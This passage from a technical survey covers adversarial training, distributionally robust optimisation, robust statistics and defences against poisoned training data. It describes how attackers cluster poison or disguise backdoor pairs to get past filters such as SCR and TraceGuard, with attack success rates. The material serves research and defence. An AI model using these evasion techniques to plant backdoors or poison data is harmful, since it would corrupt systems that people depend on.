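where ‖w‖\* is the L1 length of the weights if the adversary's moves have an L-infinity length, and the L2 length if they have an L2 length. The adversary can't change labels but can move inputs any distance. These losses never rise faster than the margin falls, so the penalty is an upper limit on the damage. The adversary gets as close to it as it likes by sending a tiny share of the probability very far in the most harmful direction. Because the adversary can split an example in this way, the result doesn't need the condition of Xu and colleagues that the classes overlap.

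When inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, the penalty may overstate the worst case. For neural networks, the link is only approximate. A small L-infinity change of size ε can raise the loss by about ε times the L1 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input, so adversarial training with a small budget acts much like a penalty on that norm.

DRO also takes the training sample as a trustworthy centre for the neighbourhood, which is a poor assumption if someone has poisoned it.

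### Certified training

An attack algorithm gives only a lower limit on the worst loss, whereas certified training minimises an upper limit. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues developed for training in 2018. It tracks the range of values each unit of the network could take if the input changed by up to ε.

Suppose the inputs to a layer lie within r of a central value μ. A layer with weights W and offsets b moves the centre to Wμ + b and changes the distance from the centre to each end of the range to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero, so we apply it to both ends of the range. At the last layer, the defender takes the lowest possible score for the true class and the highest for every other class, and trains on the resulting loss. If the true class still has the highest score,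 no allowed change can cause an error.

For a single linear layer, this gives the exact worst margin, m − ε‖w‖₁. For deeper networks, the bound is less precise because the method ignores how units depend on each other. If two units both equal x, and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but subtracting their intervals gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer, and the final bound for a network with ordinary training is usually too loose to certify anything.

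Training on the bound makes it tighter, since the network learns weights for which the intervals stay narrow. This restricts the network and usually lowers its accuracy on clean data. Computing the intervals takes about as long as two ordinary passes, less than seven-step PGD needs. The guarantee also applies to the network itself, whereas randomised smoothing certifies a vote over noisy copies of the input.

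### Attacks outside the allowed set

All of these methods depend on the defender's choice of Δ. Training against small pixel changes, for example, did not protect a CIFAR-10 model from rotations and shifts.

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues gives an idea of why protection can be so specific. Its accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker could exceed the training limit of 0.3. The network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each of which ignored pixel values below a threshold. This is an effective way to remove small changes from a dark background, but it gives no protection against an attacker who can cross the threshold. The network also seemed to resist fairly large L2 changes, but that result may be too optimistic because thresholds flatten the gradient that PGD needs.

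Adversarial training can also make a model more vulnerable to ordinary shifts in the data. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied models that can rely on a misleading cue, such as a water background in photographs of water birds. Earlier work had found that adversarial training can increase this reliance, which lowers accuracy on birds in unusual places. Using artificial data, Wang and colleagues found that the effect depends on the attack. Training against L-infinity changes could reduce reliance on the cue when its link to the label was moderately strong. It could also do so when the link was very strong, provided the genuine feature was easier to learn.

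Adversarial training may not help a model even against the attack used in training. In *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) studied changes large enough for a person to see. They found that adversarial training improved robust accuracy when data was plentiful, but could leave a model less robust than standard training did when there were few examples.

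## The three methods on one small problem

The three methods can be compared by hand on a simplified version of an example from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, and the two labels are equally common. One strong feature, s, equals y in 90% of cases and −y in the rest. Each of the 100 weak features equals 0.2y, which is small but always has the same sign as y. The attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.3.

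### Standard training and random noise

The linear classifier with the largest margin ignores the strong feature, which is sometimes wrong, and predicts the label from the sign of the weak features' average. Its clean accuracy is 100%, and every example is an L2 distance of 2 from the boundary. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.3 against the label moves the average from 0.2y to −0.1y. The classifier then gets every example wrong, so its robust accuracy is 0%.

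Random augmentation changes almost nothing, because the noisy copies give the classifier practically no errors to learn from. Suppose the defender adds independent noise to each feature, uniform between −0.3 and 0.3. The noise in one feature has a standard deviation of 0.17, but averaging over 100 features reduces this to 0.017. An error requires the average to shift by 0.2, more than 11 standard deviations, which happens in fewer than one in 4 billion copies.

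The problem comes from drawing the noise independently for each feature, not from the size of the noise. If the defender drew one random shift per copy and applied it to all the features, one copy in six would land on the wrong side of the boundary.

### Two rounds of retraining

The classifier now uses both kinds of feature. It adds b times the weak average to the strong feature and predicts the sign of the total. The table gives this total multiplied by y, so the prediction is right when the entry is positive.

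| Version of the example | Strong feature right (90%) | Strong feature wrong (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1 + 0.2b | −1 + 0.2b |
| Weak features shifted | 1 − 0.1b | −1 − 0.1b |
| All features shifted | 0.7 − 0.1b | −1.3 − 0.1b |

The first round of attacks targets the largest-margin classifier. That classifier ignores the strong feature, so the attacker has no reason to change that feature, and the attacked copies look like the second row. The defender adds these copies to the data with their correct labels and retrains. No positive b can fit the copies whose strong feature is wrong, but the retrained classifier gets everything else right if b is above 5 (from the first row) and below 10 (from the second).

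Any b between 5 and 10 therefore makes the fewest errors on the training data. Suppose training settles on b = 8. The classifier is right on 90% of the stored attacks, but it now relies on the strong feature, so a fresh attack shifts that feature too. The total for an example with a correct strong feature falls to 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, and robust accuracy returns to 0%. A defender who stopped here would have used augmentation with stored attacks, and the resulting defence would look good on its training data but be useless against fresh attacks.

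The second round adds the new attacks, which lower the upper limit on b from 10 to 7. With b = 6, clean accuracy is 100% and robust accuracy is 90%. Attacking this classifier produces only examples already in the data, so the loop ends.

Two rounds are enough because the model is so simple. When Tong and colleagues retrained the PDF detector SL2013 on EvadeML, the detector took ten rounds to reach 96%, and the attack showed clear signs of failing only after the sixth.

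### Why no classifier can exceed 90%

The attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.2 instead of 0.3, which makes them all zero whatever the label. Only the strong feature then carries any information, and it is wrong 10% of the time. No classifier, linear or not, can exceed 90% accuracy against this attack, so none can exceed 90% against the worst attack either.

Robust optimisation reaches this limit without any rounds. By the linear margin formula, the worst attack on a classifier with positive b gives the last row of the table, so the defender can minimise the worst-case error directly. Any b from 0 up to 7 gives a robust accuracy of 90%, so minimising worst-case error doesn't favour any of these values, although clean accuracy is 100% for b above 5 and only 90% for b below 5.

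The hinge loss, which is smoother, removes the indifference. Any weight on the weak features lowers the worst-case margin, so the best b is 0. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. For a linear classifier with hinge loss and features that are independent given the label, exact robust optimisation gives zero weight to every feature whose average size is within the attacker's budget.

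| Training | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Weak features only | 100% | 0% |
| Random augmentation | Practically the same | 100% | 0% |
| Retraining, one round | b = 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Retraining, two rounds | b = 6 | 100% | 90% |
| Robust optimisation, hinge loss | b = 0 | 90% | 90% |

The classifiers in the last two rows were trained with different losses, so the rows don't show that retraining is better than robust optimisation. The retrained classifier minimised the number of errors, and the robust one minimised the hinge loss. If the defender retrains with the hinge loss, a single round of attacks brings the weight on the weak features down to zero. Robust optimisation also picks a b between 5 and 7 if it counts errors and uses clean accuracy to break ties.

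The combination of 100% and 90% also depends on the attacker's budget. With a budget of 0.4, the attacker can turn each weak feature from 0.2y into −0.2y, which makes an attacked example identical to an unaltered one with the opposite label. Any classifier with a clean accuracy of 100% then has a robust accuracy of 0%. The theorem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* covers this case when the weak features are noisy and the attacker can shift them by twice their average.

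### How retraining becomes robust optimisation

Tong and colleagues remark that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues belongs to both families. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters after each small batch of examples. Continuing this process as new attacks arrive amounts to retraining. Li and colleagues had already suggested running RAD this way, with gradient steps only for the newly added attacks. Adversarial training is retraining in which each round consists of a single update.

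Robust optimisation has its own version of the retraining loop, called the cutting-plane method. As *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) describes it, the method solves the problem for a finite list of scenarios, searches for the worst scenario for that solution, adds it to the list and repeats. The method converges under certain assumptions. According to the survey, people have sometimes used it without knowing that it already existed.

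For each example, the cutting-plane method counts only the loss on the worst stored version, whereas RAD adds up the losses on all of them. In the small problem, the cutting-plane method would accept any b below 10 after one round and any b below 7 after two, just like robust optimisation. RAD also counts the unaltered examples separately, which is why it rules out values below 5. Adding up the losses happens to help here, but it led RAD to pick the worse filter in the earlier case of filters A and B.

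Retraining therefore approaches robust optimisation when the attacks aim to maximise the defender's loss and are close to the worst possible, and the defender recomputes them often. Retraining can fail when the search for attacks is too weak. In the small problem, an attacker has to shift at least 67 of the 100 weak features to fool the largest-margin classifier. A search that changes at most 66 finds no evasions, so retraining stops at once and returns a classifier that the full attack beats every time.

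### Keeping or discarding old attacks

Suppose the defender trains only on the latest attacks. After the first attack, every weak feature equals −0.1y, so the largest-margin classifier gives these features negative weights and misclassifies every unaltered example. The attacker then shifts the weak features the other way, to 0.5y, and the next classifier gives them positive weights again. This cycle never ends, and robust accuracy is 0% in every round.

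Balcan and colleagues proved that training can fail to converge in this way, and they observed it in an experiment with 2,000 weak features and a strong feature that was right 70% of the time. Training on the latest attacks gave 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while exact robust optimisation gave 70% on both.

Adversarial training also discards its attacks, but this matters less because it makes only one small update before computing new ones. On a task with handwritten zeros and ones, Balcan and colleagues found that one gradient step per attack gave about the same robust accuracy as exact robust optimisation. Taking two steps lowered robust accuracy by about 10 points, and taking three lowered it by almost 20. The model overshoots when it fits one batch of attacks too well before training on the next.

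A defender can also forget whole types of attack. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) hardened a CIFAR-10 model against L2 changes, then introduced three more attacks one at a time: a spatial distortion called StAdv, L-infinity changes and a colour shift. They compared ways of fine-tuning the model after adding each attack. Every method recomputed the attacks against the current model, so the defender kept or discarded types of attack rather than stored examples. The table gives the share of test images that the model classified correctly under every attack known so far.

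| Fine-tuning on | After StAdv | After L-infinity | After colour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 41.05% | 7.95% | 2.49% |
| One known attack per batch, favouring those with high loss | 48.13% | 28.96% | 29.44% |
| Worst known attack for each image | 51.32% | 35.18% | 36.02% |

Fine-tuning on StAdv alone cut accuracy under the L2 attack from 69.7% to 45.45%, while both methods that kept the old attack held it at about 57%. When the newest attack was L-infinity, accuracy under the L2 attack recovered to 70.53% without any L2 training, but accuracy under StAdv fell from 54.5% to 11.17%. Keeping old attacks evidently matters most when the new ones don't resemble them. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) also found forgetting in every sequence of attacks it tested, and the forgetting was worst when the attacks went from difficult to easy.

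Training against the worst known attack takes more computation because every known attack has to be run to find it. The last update took 8.45 hours, compared with 2.34 hours using one attack per batch. Dai and colleagues recovered much of the difference in accuracy by adding a penalty on how much an attack can change the model's outputs. With the penalty, the one-attack method ended at 34.92% accuracy and its last update took 3.35 hours. However, the penalty was also used in the initial training, which doubled the time for that stage.

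### Attackers with goals of their own

Robust optimisation assumes a zero-sum game, but many real attackers gain only from certain errors. In the small problem, let +1 mean spam and suppose only spammers alter their messages. The weak features of spam can fall from 0.2 to −0.1, but those of legitimate mail stay at −0.2. A filter that flags every message with a weak average above −0.15 then makes no errors, with or without an attack. The 90% limit no longer applies because it depends on the attacker altering both kinds of message.

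RAD would find this filter after one round, because RAD attacks only malicious examples. Robust optimisation would also find it if the defender allowed changes only to spam. But an attacker who could also alter legitimate mail would get all of that mail blocked, and the filter's accuracy would drop to 50%.

Penalising the attacker differently can reverse which classifier is safer. Suppose the attacker can shift any feature by any amount but is penalised for the total change. Fooling the largest-margin classifier takes a total change of 20, because the 100 weak features add up to 20y and the attacker must bring that sum to zero. Fooling a classifier that uses only the strong feature takes a change of 1. Training for the worst shift of 0.3 per feature would therefore make the defender much more vulnerable to this attacker.

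In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) measured what a defender can gain from knowing the attacker's goal. On CIFAR-10, one type of attacker benefits only when the model confuses an animal with a vehicle, and another only when the model confuses two kinds of animal or two kinds of vehicle. The researchers trained one network against each type and compared it with ordinary adversarial training, which prepares for any error.

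| Opponent profits from | Trained against | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against this opponent | Accuracy when any error pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal–vehicle confusions | This opponent | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| Animal–vehicle confusions | Any error | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
| Confusions within a group | This opponent | 78.9% | 52.5% | 40.7% |
| Confusions within a group | Any error | 79.8% | 49.6% | 45.5% |

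Knowing the goal helped most against the animal–vehicle opponent. Ordinary attacks mostly cause confusions within a group, so an opponent who wants such confusions is already close to a full adversary. If the opponent benefits from every error, the two training objectives are identical. The last column shows the harm from guessing the goal wrong. For the animal–vehicle opponent, this is 12 points, twice the 6-point gain from guessing right.

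Even in a zero-sum game, the attack has to maximise the right quantity, because the change that produces the highest cross-entropy may not cause an error. Robey and colleagues point out that this problem grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the cross-entropy can reach about 6.9 while the model's answer is still correct.

Gradient-based robust optimisation doesn't work for some models. Three of the four PDF detectors had yes-or-no features, and EvadeML edits whole files, so there was no gradient to follow from the loss back to the attacker's choices. Tong and colleagues used retraining throughout because it was the only defence they could apply to every detector and every attack. They acknowledge that robust optimisation methods built for such detectors might perform better if anyone developed them.

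## Why poisoned training data calls for a different objective

The small problem assumed clean training data and an attacker who acted only after training. Under those conditions, it makes sense to concentrate on the examples with the highest loss, because they show where the model is weakest. If someone has poisoned the training data, however, the examples with the highest loss may be the poisoned ones, and concentrating on them would then help the attacker.

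### Contamination before and after the decision

For Blanchet and colleagues, the "decision" is the choice of parameters, and the right objective depends on whether the data changes before or after it. If the change comes afterwards, the defender prepares for the worst distribution Q in a set 𝓑 around the training sample:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{B}(\hat P_n)}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(\theta,z)\big]$$

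If the change came beforehand, the defender can search a set 𝓡 of possible clean versions of the sample, such as every version with a tenth of the points removed, and fit the model to the most favourable one:

$$\min_\theta\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal{R}(\hat P_n)}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(\theta,z)\big]$$

The first objective is pessimistic and gives extra weight to points with high losses. The second is optimistic and discounts them.

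Suppose a company estimates a number θ from ten observations, nine at 0 and one at 10, with squared loss (θ − x)². Standard training gives the mean, which is 1. A common pessimistic objective, conditional value at risk (CVaR), minimises the average of the worst losses, here the worst fifth. For θ between 0 and 5, the two highest losses are (10 − θ)² and θ², and their average is lowest at θ = 5. An optimistic objective drops the largest loss and gives θ = 0, where the other nine losses are all zero.

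| Objective | Estimate | Loss at each 0 | Loss at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all losses | 1 | 1 | 81 |
| Average of the worst fifth | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Average without the largest loss | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If the point at 10 is poison, the right answer is 0, and the pessimistic estimate is five times as far off as the ordinary mean. If the point represents a real minority that will appear in deployment, an estimate of 5 gives both groups the same loss, while an estimate of 0 gives the minority a loss of 100. The ten numbers are identical in both cases, so the choice of objective can't be based on the data alone. The company has the same problem with its spam filter, because legitimate mail in a language that few customers use can have as high a loss as planted mail.

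An attacker who moves the poison to 1,000 raises the mean to 100 and the pessimistic estimate to 500, but the optimistic estimate stays at 0. An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted points that can push it arbitrarily far. One corrupted point is enough to do this to the mean. Dropping one loss protects against only one bad point.

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) describes how the two objectives can use the same set of distributions. Suppose the set contains every version of the sample with one point deleted. The pessimistic objective deletes a 0, which raises the estimate to 10/9, or about 1.1. The optimistic objective deletes the 10.

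Optimistic objectives also reproduce several classical robust estimators. In one case that Blanchet and colleagues describe, the defender minimises a weighted sum of the squared errors of n points, and can choose any positive weights whose reciprocals add up to n². The best weights are inversely proportional to each point's distance from θ, which makes the objective the square of the average distance. The median minimises this objective, and in the example the median is 0.

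### What the defender has to assume

In *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) argue that the real problem is a lack of assumptions about the clean distribution, rather than pessimism. If the clean distribution could be anything, a planted outlier looks the same as a genuine rare observation, so any set that is sure to contain the clean distribution must allow for both. Removing outliers is justified only if the defender knows that the clean distribution rarely produces them.

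Suppose the company knows that honest observations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that at most a tenth of the data is corrupt. A curve centred near 0 can account for nine of the ten points, whereas a curve centred at 5 is five standard deviations from all nine. Once the company rules out such curves, even the worst remaining case leads to an estimate near 0.

Chan and colleagues also criticise the optimistic objective because its supporters justify it by its resemblance to established estimators instead of deriving it from a guarantee. This criticism is only partly fair, because Blanchet and colleagues cite a theorem that an optimistic objective estimates a mean with the best achievable dependence on the contamination, the number of features and the sample size. But the theorem holds only when the clean data has thin tails and the candidate distributions are restricted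 to those whose mean barely moves when a small share of the points is removed. It therefore supports Chan and colleagues' main argument that protection against poison depends on assumptions about the clean data.

### Trimmed losses

Most recent work on this problem uses the strong contamination model, in which an adversary sees the whole clean sample and replaces a share ε of it with any data it chooses. The adversary in Huber's 1964 model is weaker because it mixes in bad data without seeing the sample and can't remove good examples.

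The simplest defence is to trim the losses:

1. Compute the loss of the current model on every example.
2. Drop the share ε of examples with the highest losses.
3. Update the model on the rest, and repeat.

In the ten-point example, trimming from the mean of 1 removes the point at 10 immediately. With many features, trimming can instead remove clean points and keep poisoned ones, as Li and colleagues (2025) show with a counterexample. Suppose the task is to estimate the mean of examples with 10,000 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean example is about 100 from the origin. The adversary replaces 10% of the data with copies of a point that has 100 for the first feature and 0 for the rest.

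The mean of the corrupted data is about 10 on the first feature. The squared distance from this mean is about 10,100 to a typical clean example but only 8,100 to a planted one, so trimming the farthest examples discards only clean ones. The planted share rises to 11%, and the estimate moves from 10 to about 11, further from the true mean of 0.

### Robust mean estimation

The planted examples are at an ordinary distance from the origin, but they all lie in the same direction, where they raise the variance from 1 to about 900. Robust mean estimation looks for directions like this. The version that Li and colleagues set out works as follows:

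1. Give every example the same weight.
2. Compute the weighted mean, and find the direction in which the weighted data varies most.
3. Score each example by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
4. Take the highest-scoring examples that together hold a share ε of the weight. Cut the weight of each by its score divided by the highest score, so that the top scorer's weight falls to zero.
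5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until more than 2ε of the total weight is gone, and return the last mean computed.

In the example, each planted point scores about 8,100 and most clean points score about 100. The first pass removes all the planted points, and the next mean is close to 0. Later passes remove some clean points, which hardly changes the result.

This works because a small group of points can't move the mean far without raising the variance. If a share ε of the examples is a distance D from the rest, it shifts the mean by εD and adds roughly εD² to the variance. If the filter has brought the variance down to within a constant factor of its clean level σ², then D is at most of order σ/√ε and the shift is at most of order σ√ε, regardless of the number of features. By contrast, the error from taking the median of each feature separately can grow with the square root of the number of features.

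If the only assumption about the clean data is a limit on its variance, no method can guarantee an error in the mean smaller than order σ√ε. The clean data might include a share ε of genuine points at a distance σ/√ε from the rest, which shift the mean by σ√ε. If an adversary replaces them with ordinary points, the sample looks the same as one that never contained them, so no method can distinguish the two cases.

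### Treating the two problems separately

Li and colleagues use this estimator on a problem with both kinds of error. An adversary corrupts a share ε of the training data, and the deployment data may also differ from the clean distribution by a Wasserstein distance of up to ρ. Their objective considers shifts from the clean distribution P₀ instead of from the corrupted sample:

$$\min_w\ \max_{Q:\,W_1(Q,P_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(w;x,y)\big]\ =\ \min_w\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\ell(w;x,y)\big]+\rho\,\zeta\,\lVert w\rVert_*\Big\}$$

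The right-hand side is the same regularised form that DRO takes for linear models with clean data, with ζ as the steepest slope of the loss. The penalty doesn't depend on the data, so poisoned examples can't affect it. The defender still has to minimise the average clean loss using corrupted examples. To update w, the algorithm multiplies each input by a bounded coefficient and averages the results using robust mean estimation. The problem reduces to ordinary learning from contaminated data when ρ is zero and to ordinary DRO when ε is zero.

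The guarantee has four main conditions:

- The model is linear, and its loss is convex with a slope of at most ζ. The hinge, logistic and absolute losses qualify.
- The clean inputs have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. The labels can be anything.
- The shift at deployment changes inputs but not labels.
- The sample size is at least of order d log d/ε for d features, and larger if the weights may be large.

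With high probability, the worst-case loss of the resulting model is within order σζ‖w\*‖√ε of the best achievable, where w\* is the optimal set of weights. Reducing the contamination ε from 4% to 1% therefore halves this bound. According to the paper, this is the first guarantee that covers both problems at once and comes with an efficient algorithm.

An adversary with a Wasserstein (W₁) budget of ρ can make the average squared loss arbitrarily large. Moving a share p of the data by a distance ρ/p uses the whole budget but adds about p(ρ/p)² = ρ²/p to the loss, which grows without limit as p shrinks.

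The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex in the weights, or other ways of measuring the shift. It therefore doesn't apply to adversarial training, in which every input has its own budget. The defender has to supply ε and σ, and the bound applies to the loss, which may only roughly track the number of errors. The paper's main text reports no experiments. A genuine minority that makes up less than ε of the data may lose its influence along with the poison, with only the penalty to protect it.

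### One set for both kinds of error

An alternative is to make a single ambiguity set large enough to cover both problems. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, consider every distribution that an adversary can reach from the training data by replacing a share ε and moving the rest by an average of up to ρ. If the poisoning and the later shift stay within these limits, the set contains the deployment distribution, so the worst-case loss over the set is an upper bound on the deployment loss. They also prove that their procedure is efficient to compute and that its excess loss is optimal in the worst case.

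Li and colleagues argue that this objective still emphasises outliers. With ρ = 0, the adversary moves a share ε of the data from the points with the lowest losses to the worst possible point. Suppose ε is 10% in the ten-point example and observations must lie between 0 and 10. The adversary then moves one of the zeros to 10, which in effect doubles the poison and raises the defender's estimate from 1 to 2. Li and colleagues add that the error bound grows with the dimension of the data, and they consider the method better suited to outliers that appear after training.

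The version Nietert and colleagues designed for computation also limits how spread out the clean data can be, which weakens the objection. If the company knows that the average squared distance from 0 is at most 1, no plausible distribution can have more than 1% of its mass at 10, and the estimate falls from 2 to 0.1. Li and colleagues regard this limit as an aid to computation and analyse what happens when it is very loose. But Chan and colleagues consider this kind of assumption necessary, so the objection is strongest when the defender knows little about the clean data.

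*Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) argues that even an ordinary Wasserstein ball can resist outliers if its radius is large enough to include the clean distribution but too small to include the outlying one. In the example, the sample is at distance 1 from the distribution with every point at 0 and distance 9 from the one with every point at 10, so any radius between 1 and 9 works. With absolute loss, the worst-case average loss over the ball is the sample's average loss plus the radius. Minimising it gives the median, 0, whatever the radius, so in this case the protection comes from the loss function rather than the ball.

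Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, combined the two objectives differently. They found that DRO performed poorly and erratically on large real datasets, and traced the problem to outliers. At each step, DORO drops the share ε of examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest, which made the results better and more stable. But when there is no shift to prepare for, DORO reduces to trimming, so it fails on the 10,000-feature example. Li and colleagues also point out that nobody has proved that the algorithm minimises DORO's objective.

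Several papers from 2026 treat contamination at training and at deployment separately. In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) assume clean training data and prepare only for outliers at deployment. Their method limits the adversary to a region that holds most of the training data, which keeps the worst case finite. In a simulated stock-ordering problem with sudden surges in demand, it gave a better balance of average cost and variability than the method of Nietert and colleagues, and took 1.3 seconds instead of 23.5. This doesn't settle the dispute over poisoning, since the training data was clean. Chen and colleagues also note that it is impossible to tell from training data alone how much contamination to expect at deployment.

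*Wasserstein Filtering* (2026) deals with the earlier stage, selecting samples to recover the clean distribution after an adversary has altered some of the data. If the recovered distribution is within a distance r of the clean one, a defender could cover every shift of up to ρ by applying DRO with a radius of ρ + r. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) addresses both arbitrary outliers in the training data and a possible change in the mix of subgroups at deployment.

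Poisoned examples don't have to produce high losses. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (2026) tested contamination that stayed within the normal range of the data. When 60% of the data was contaminated, squared loss and Huber's loss, which grows more slowly for large errors, gave almost the same test error, about 0.76 to 0.77. Training only on a small audited sample reduced the error to about 0.37. Clean examples are a minority at that level of contamination, so a defender needs outside information, such as an audit, to know which examples to trust.

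## Defences against poisoned training data and how they performed

The guarantee from Li and colleagues (2025) covers only linear models. Defenders of neural networks have mostly filtered out suspicious examples, diluted the poison with strong augmentation, simulated poisoning during training, or trained many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote. Of these methods, only voting gives a provable limit on how much poison it can tolerate. Most of the image experiments below date from 2018 to 2022 and used small pictures and networks, so we can learn more from them about how the defences work and fail than about current systems.

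### Filtering the data and retraining

A filter scores every training example by how unusual it looks, discards the highest scorers and trains on the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five scores:

- the distance to the average of the example's class
- the same distance measured only along the line between the two class averages
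- the loss under a model trained on all the data, poison included
- the part of the example that lies outside the main directions in which the data varies
- the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour

The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data, and each filter then removed 5% of each class. For the Enron spam dataset, the attacker added about 124 emails to the 4,137 clean ones, and the filter removed about 213.

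The filters stopped every older attack the researchers tried. The researchers then designed new attacks to evade the filters. With the filters in place, these attacks raised a linear SVM's error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews.

One of the attacks' two main ideas is to cluster the poison. If the 124 emails are copies of two, each has dozens of identical neighbours, so its distance to the fifth-nearest is zero, which defeats the nearest-neighbour filter. Clustering also defeats the loss filter, because a model that fits one copy fits them all. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering need not weaken the attack. If the region that the filter accepts is fixed and convex for each class, then any SVM or logistic regression model that an attacker can produce with many different poisoned points can also be produced with copies of two, one per class. Deleting duplicates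 doesn't help much, since the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

Clustering the poisoned points doesn't defeat filters based on class averages, because 3% of the data can't move an average far. To get past these filters, the attacker searches for the most harmful points they would still accept. One quick way is to pick a bad model, then look for points that would make training produce it. The attacker can also require those points to have a low loss under the bad model, so that a defence that removes the points with the highest loss would leave them in place.

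A stronger penalty on large weights can make poisoning more harmful. A heavily penalised SVM can't fit the poisoned points, so they continue to distort its decision boundary.

The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, which few real attackers would. The filters were also fully automatic, whereas a person reading the planted emails might have noticed that their word counts didn't correspond to real sentences.

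### Catching the poison and stopping the attack

A filter can catch most of the poison without stopping the attack, so recent work measures both. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, filter images as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data and record its internal features for every image.
2. Approximate each image's features by a weighted average of the features of trusted images from the same class, and subtract the result.
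3. Look for a class in which the remainders of many images shift in the same direction, and discard the images that lie far along it.

SCR treats a coordinated group of examples as evidence of poisoning, whereas the nearest-neighbour filter treats it as evidence that the examples are normal. Across twelve backdoor attacks and three datasets, SCR caught more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly removed fewer than 2% of the clean ones. Against the retrained models, the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average, and clean accuracy was within 0.3 points of what a perfect filter would have given.

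SCR needs trusted images. These tests used 30 per class, which is 300 for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for CIFAR-100. A company whose data supply is compromised may not know which images to trust. SCR also assumes that the attacker has a single target class.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters pairs of images and text without trusted examples. It looks for signs that a group of pairs is teaching the model the same thing, such as a phrase that recurs alongside unrelated images. In 19 tests, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. After retraining, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 tests, although one of the 19 attacks had worked only 0.02% of the time without a defence.

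In one of the failures, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned pairs, but the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. To find out why, the researchers removed only the poisoned pairs that TraceGuard had detected, which left the success rate at 79%. Removing all the poisoned pairs cut it to 1.55%, so the few that the filter missed were enough to keep the attack working.

Another control showed that the benefit depended on which pairs were discarded, and did not come merely from training on less data. Against an attack called BadCLIP++, discarding the same number of pairs at random left the attack's success rate above 87%, compared with 4.2% for TraceGuard.

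TraceGuard has other weaknesses. It missed the BadCLIP++ poison at all four tested rates below 5%, and a real attacker may well control less than 5% of the training data. It also removed 5–10% of the examples from data with no poison, or 20% when the data came from mixed sources. When an attacker who knew the method varied the wording of one attack, TraceGuard caught only 13% of the poison, and the attack's success rate rose from 1.55% to 16.49%. However, evading the filter sometimes weakened the attack. When the attacker disguised both images and text in BadCLIP++, TraceGuard caught only 1% of the poison, but the attack's success rate without any defence fell from 87% to 8%.

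### Mixup and CutMix against poisons

Defenders can use data augmentation without knowing which examples are poisoned. A targeted attack on a neural network usually creates a small region around one image where the model gives the wrong label. Mixup's blended images make such regions harder to form, and CutMix's pasted rectangles can cut up or cover a backdoor patch.

*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested data augmentation against both types of attack on CIFAR-10. For the backdoor attack, the researchers put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on either all or a tenth of the training images in one class. The attack succeeded if the model classified a patched image from another class as belonging to that one.

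| Training | Attack success, all patched | Clean accuracy, all patched | Attack success, 10% patched | Clean accuracy, 10% patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 85% | 57% | 94% |
| Mixup | 100% | 85% | 42% | 95% |
| CutMix | 36% | 94% | 23% | 95% |

Mixup had no effect when every image in the class had the patch, since blending makes the patch fainter but leaves it whole. Clean accuracy was low in that case because the model had learned to recognise the class by its patch and therefore missed most of the class's unpatched test images, which make up a tenth of the test set. CutMix forced the model to learn what the objects looked like and restored the nine points of clean accuracy.

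The second attack was Witches' Brew, a targeted attack that slightly alters 1% of the training images and leaves their labels correct. In the adaptive version, the attacker prepares the poison on a model trained with the same defence. The researchers also tested differentially private training, which limits each example's effect on the model by clipping its gradient and adding noise.

| Training | Success of basic attack | Success of adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
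|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Differentially private, less noise | 77% | 86% | 91.33% |
| Differentially private, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
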